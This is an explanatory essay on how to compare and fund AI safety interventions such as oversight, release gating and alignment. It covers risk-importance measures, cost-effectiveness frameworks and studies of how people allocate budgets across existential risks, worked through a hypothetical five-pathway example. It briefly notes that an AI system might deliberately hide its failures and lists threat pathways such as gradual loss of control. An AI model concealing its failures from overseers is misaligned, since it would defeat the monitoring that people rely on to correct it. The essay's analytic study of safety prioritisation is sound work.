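Safeguards should be compared by the catastrophes that still happen when deciding which to improve, and gating accounts for the most of these. The decision to cut a safeguard should depend on the catastrophes it already averts. By that standard, alignment is nearly as important as gating, although its Fussell-Vesely importance is by far the lowest. A very reliable part always scores low on that measure because improving it can reduce risk only slightly. US nuclear guidance therefore commonly flags a part if perfecting it would cut the estimated risk by more than 0.5%, or if its certain failure would more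 than double the risk.

The two ways of calculating Fussell-Vesely importance can disagree when there are backup pathways. The probability version counts every accident that the part's failure contributed to, while the other version counts only those that wouldn't have happened without it. *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions* (VanderWeele, 2010) makes the same distinction for whole pathways, between the proportion of disease due to a pathway and the proportion that removing the pathway would eliminate.

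Safety interventions are much easier to compare in engineering than in AI. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, and those parts don't deliberately hide their failures, as an AI system might.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources, often compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, helped to popularise the method. Its usual form is a product of three ratios:

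> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. Splitting it up is useful because each part may be easier to estimate than the whole. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that gets $10 million a year, but only a 1% increase for one that gets $100 million.

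The method suits problems that don't overlap, such as malaria and factory farming. It can give badly wrong answers when people use the solo share as the scale for interventions against the same catastrophe. Suppose that gating gets 10 million dollars a year and alignment gets 100 million, and that each 1% increase in money solves 0.5% of the problem. If the sizes of the problems are their solo shares, 80 for gating and 65 for alignment, an extra million dollars averts 4 catastrophes through gating and about 0.33 through alignment.

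But existing safeguards already prevent most of those catastrophes. With all three interventions in place, only 10 of the remaining catastrophes are on pathways that gating covers, and 3.5 are on pathways that alignment covers. Calculated from those numbers, the extra million averts 0.5 through gating and about 0.02 through alignment. Gating still averts more here, but using the solo shares overstated its benefit by a factor of 8 and alignment's by a factor of about 19. That error could lead a funder to make the wrong choice between AI safety and an unrelated cause like malaria.

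The method also assumes that the three ratios stay constant over the range of spending being considered. But funding one intervention changes the scale of the others, since oversight no longer needs to stop the catastrophes that better gating prevents. An intervention might also be neglected for a good reason, such as a failed earlier attempt. That should show up as low tractability, but it is easy to miss if nobody recorded the failure.

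Published estimates of AI risk are hard to use for comparing interventions, because they mostly divide up the risk rather than the work of reducing it. Carlsmith's six premises each have a solo share of 100%, so his model can't rank interventions until somebody estimates how much work it would take to make each premise less likely. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* compares whole risks, putting the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6 and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. If the risks are independent, removing the AI risk would lower the total from about 17% to about 7%, a solo share of a little over half. That is a reason to work on AI risk, but it doesn't help anyone choose between alignment research and release checks.

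### Practicality, ethics and cost

Suzuki and VanderWeele point out in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials* that when many causes belong to the same pathway, eliminating any one of them disables the pathway by definition. The pathway therefore gives no reason to prefer one target over another, so the choice has to depend on which cause people can remove most practically, ethically and cheaply.

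AI safety interventions can have large ethical drawbacks, which a share of risk doesn't measure. A company could block misuse by reading everything its customers write, or by selling only to customers whose identity it has checked. These might prevent the same number of catastrophes, but the first takes some privacy from every customer and the second shuts out people who can't prove who they are. A ban on all sufficiently capable systems would block every pathway in the example, but it would also prevent any benefits those systems could have brought to medicine or science.

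Money is easier to include. Oversight leads in the last row of the first table because it is cheap, but that lead depends on made-up costs. If oversight cost more than 2.5, instead of the assumed 2, it would fall behind gating.

Even a correct figure per unit of cost can lead to a bad purchase if the interventions are all-or-nothing. Here are the best purchases for different budgets in the example.

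| Budget | Best purchase | Catastrophes averted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Oversight | 42.5 |
| 5 | Gating | 48 |
| 7 | Oversight and gating | 69.5 |
| 12 | Gating and alignment | 76 |
| 14 | All three | 83.5 |

With a budget of 12, someone who always bought the best value first would choose oversight and then gating, averting 69.5 catastrophes. The remaining 5 would be too little for alignment. Skipping oversight would leave enough for both gating and alignment, which together avert 76. No single ranking of the interventions gives the right answer at every budget, so they should be compared as combinations.

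Emergency planners have models for this. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) describes a decision maker with a fixed budget who chooses among projects, some of which reduce the risk of one event and others the risk of several. Each project has a number between 0 and 1 for each event, and a smaller number means the project reduces the event's probability more. In the five-pathway example, the pathways would be the events, and oversight would get 0.5 on the first three and 1, meaning no effect, on the other two. The model also covers projects that make an event less harmful if it happens, which the example leaves out. Food stockpiles might save many people during an AI-assisted pandemic without making one less likely.

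### How people divide money among several risks

The previous section's rule about halving failure rates concerned several layers of defence against one threat. When the threats are separate, we must survive all of them, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among such threats and tested whether people divide it that way.

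Suppose that risk *i* has a survival probability of *sᵢ* with no spending, and that spending the whole budget on it would raise this by *aᵢ*, its addressability. The aim is to maximise the product of all the survival probabilities. The best allocation provably depends only on the ratio *sᵢ* ÷ *aᵢ*, called complacency, and the money should go to the risks where it is lowest. Once spending raises the lowest ratio to the next lowest, the rest of the money should be shared between those risks, and so on.

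The ratio means that a risk deserves more money, all else being equal, if we are less likely to survive it. Suppose we have a 20% chance of surviving one risk and an 80% chance of surviving another, so our chance of surviving both is 16%. The whole budget could add 10 points to the first chance or 15 points to the second. Spending it on the first raises our chance of surviving both to 24% (0.3 × 0.8), while spending it on the second raises it only to 19% (0.2 × 0.95), despite the larger gain in points. Splitting the money evenly gives about 22%.

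Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent extinction, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. Each person saw six problems from a set of 120. Across two experiments, 2,072 people completed the task and passed an attention check.

Participants rightly gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula to these choices and to the best allocations. Participants gave the response to spending about 80% of the weight it had in the best allocations, and the survival probability only about a quarter.

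The second experiment tested whether people would allocate the budget better if they were given the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. One version also gave how many times larger each survival probability would become if the whole budget went to that risk. Neither version improved the allocations, and 59% of the people who saw the multiplying factors failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

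The study provides limited evidence about AI policy. Its participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating it with policymakers. They also assumed that each extra dollar achieves as much as the last, which they call unrealistic. Their other assumption, that the risks are independent and money spent on one does nothing about the others, fits badly with AI safety, where one intervention may block several pathways.

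The effect is also much weaker when the risks are small. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that in one of the study's examples the chances of disaster are 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Adam Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. He calculated that if the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the first risk is worth 10% more than the same improvement against the second. If the first survival probability is 80% instead, it is worth about 24% more.

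In the five-pathway example, the largest pathway happens in 50 of the 1,000 futures and gradual loss of control in 10. Even if the pathways were independent, raising the chance of surviving the largest one by a percentage point would be worth only about 4% more than doing the same for gradual loss of control. For a pessimist who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving misaligned AI and an 80% chance of surviving misuse, raising the first chance by a percentage point is worth four times as much as raising the second by a point. So people who disagree about how likely catastrophe is may rank the same interventions differently, even if they agree about what each one achieves.

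A second study, the preprint *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, uses smaller risks of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Its participants play 100 rounds and lose their whole accumulated bonus if they draw the extinction outcome. This is closer to a developer taking a modest risk with each new model.

Elga and colleagues' advice would help even when interventions overlap. They recommend showing decision makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of options with a figure for each. In the example with a budget of 12, decision makers would compare "gating and alignment, 76" with "oversight and gating, 69.5", and would not have to work out how the separate figures combine.

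### What the solo share is good for

A solo share is easier to estimate than the alternatives because it doesn't require knowing how well an intervention works, what it costs or what else will be in place. For AI, all three are often guesses.

An intervention's solo share also limits how much risk it can avert by itself, however well people carry it out. If alignment has a solo share of 65%, we can reject a claim that better alignment training alone would avert 80% of the risk without examining the proposal's budget or methods. The limit is most useful when it is low. In the example, monitoring that covers only AI systems inside the company that developed them has a solo share of 15%, so better monitoring software cannot make it a complete safety strategy.

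The limit applies to an intervention acting alone. An intervention added to others can avert a larger share when there are backup pathways. In the earlier version of the example, thieves would cause a catastrophe in 10 futures if the released system didn't, so oversight alone averts 75 catastrophes. If perfect security has already stopped the theft, adding oversight averts 85, because the thieves are no longer a backup pathway. An intervention with a modest solo share can therefore be worth more as part of a package than alone, and its solo share doesn't measure that added value.

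Calculating solo shares also reveals gaps in coverage, because it requires asking which interventions would block each pathway. In the five-pathway table, the row for theft has no intervention, so at least 5 catastrophes would remain even if oversight, gating and alignment all worked. The row for gradual loss of control has only gating, so nothing else would block that pathway if the gates failed. These rows may be more useful than the totals to a funder who wants to support something new.

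They show gaps only among the pathways that somebody listed. Levine describes a similar mistake in breast cancer research, where people have used an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75% isn't understood or has no known cause. The fraction estimates how much disease would be prevented by removing those factors, not how much of the disease we understand. Similarly, if three interventions together cover 95% of the listed risk, more than 5% of the real risk may be left.

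### What a claim of "X% of the risk" should state

An estimate of the share of risk an intervention would avert should come with the pathways counted, the probability assigned to each, and the period covered. Gating's 80% includes 10 points for gradual loss of control, which gating would lose if each release were judged separately. Without the list of pathways, a reader can't see that or check whether a backup would have led to the same catastrophe.

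Comparisons should also state the baseline, meaning which other safeguards are in place. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, argue that policy measures should account explicitly for how common an exposure is today. For AI, that means starting from the safeguards that developers already have. The baseline can also include safeguards that don't exist yet. Ord's risk estimates allow for humanity starting to take these risks much more seriously, and he says they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. A reader who subtracts the benefit of future safety work from his figures would count some of that benefit twice.

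The last two things to compare are effectiveness and coverage, which people easily confuse. Coverage is the share of the relevant futures in which the developer responsible has adopted the intervention, however well it works. More research may improve effectiveness, while increasing coverage usually requires agreements or laws.

Stating all four can change a claim a lot. "Gating would avert 80% of the risk" is true of the five pathways if every developer has perfect gates and there are no other safeguards. If gates work 60% of the time, the figure falls to 48%. If the developers who adopt them also account for only 70% of the relevant futures, it falls to about 34%. Suppose oversight and alignment are already in place, are 50% and 80% effective, and fail independently. Gating then adds about 10.5%. It would add even less if the developers who adopt gates also have the best monitoring and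 alignment, since their gates would have fewer catastrophes left to prevent.
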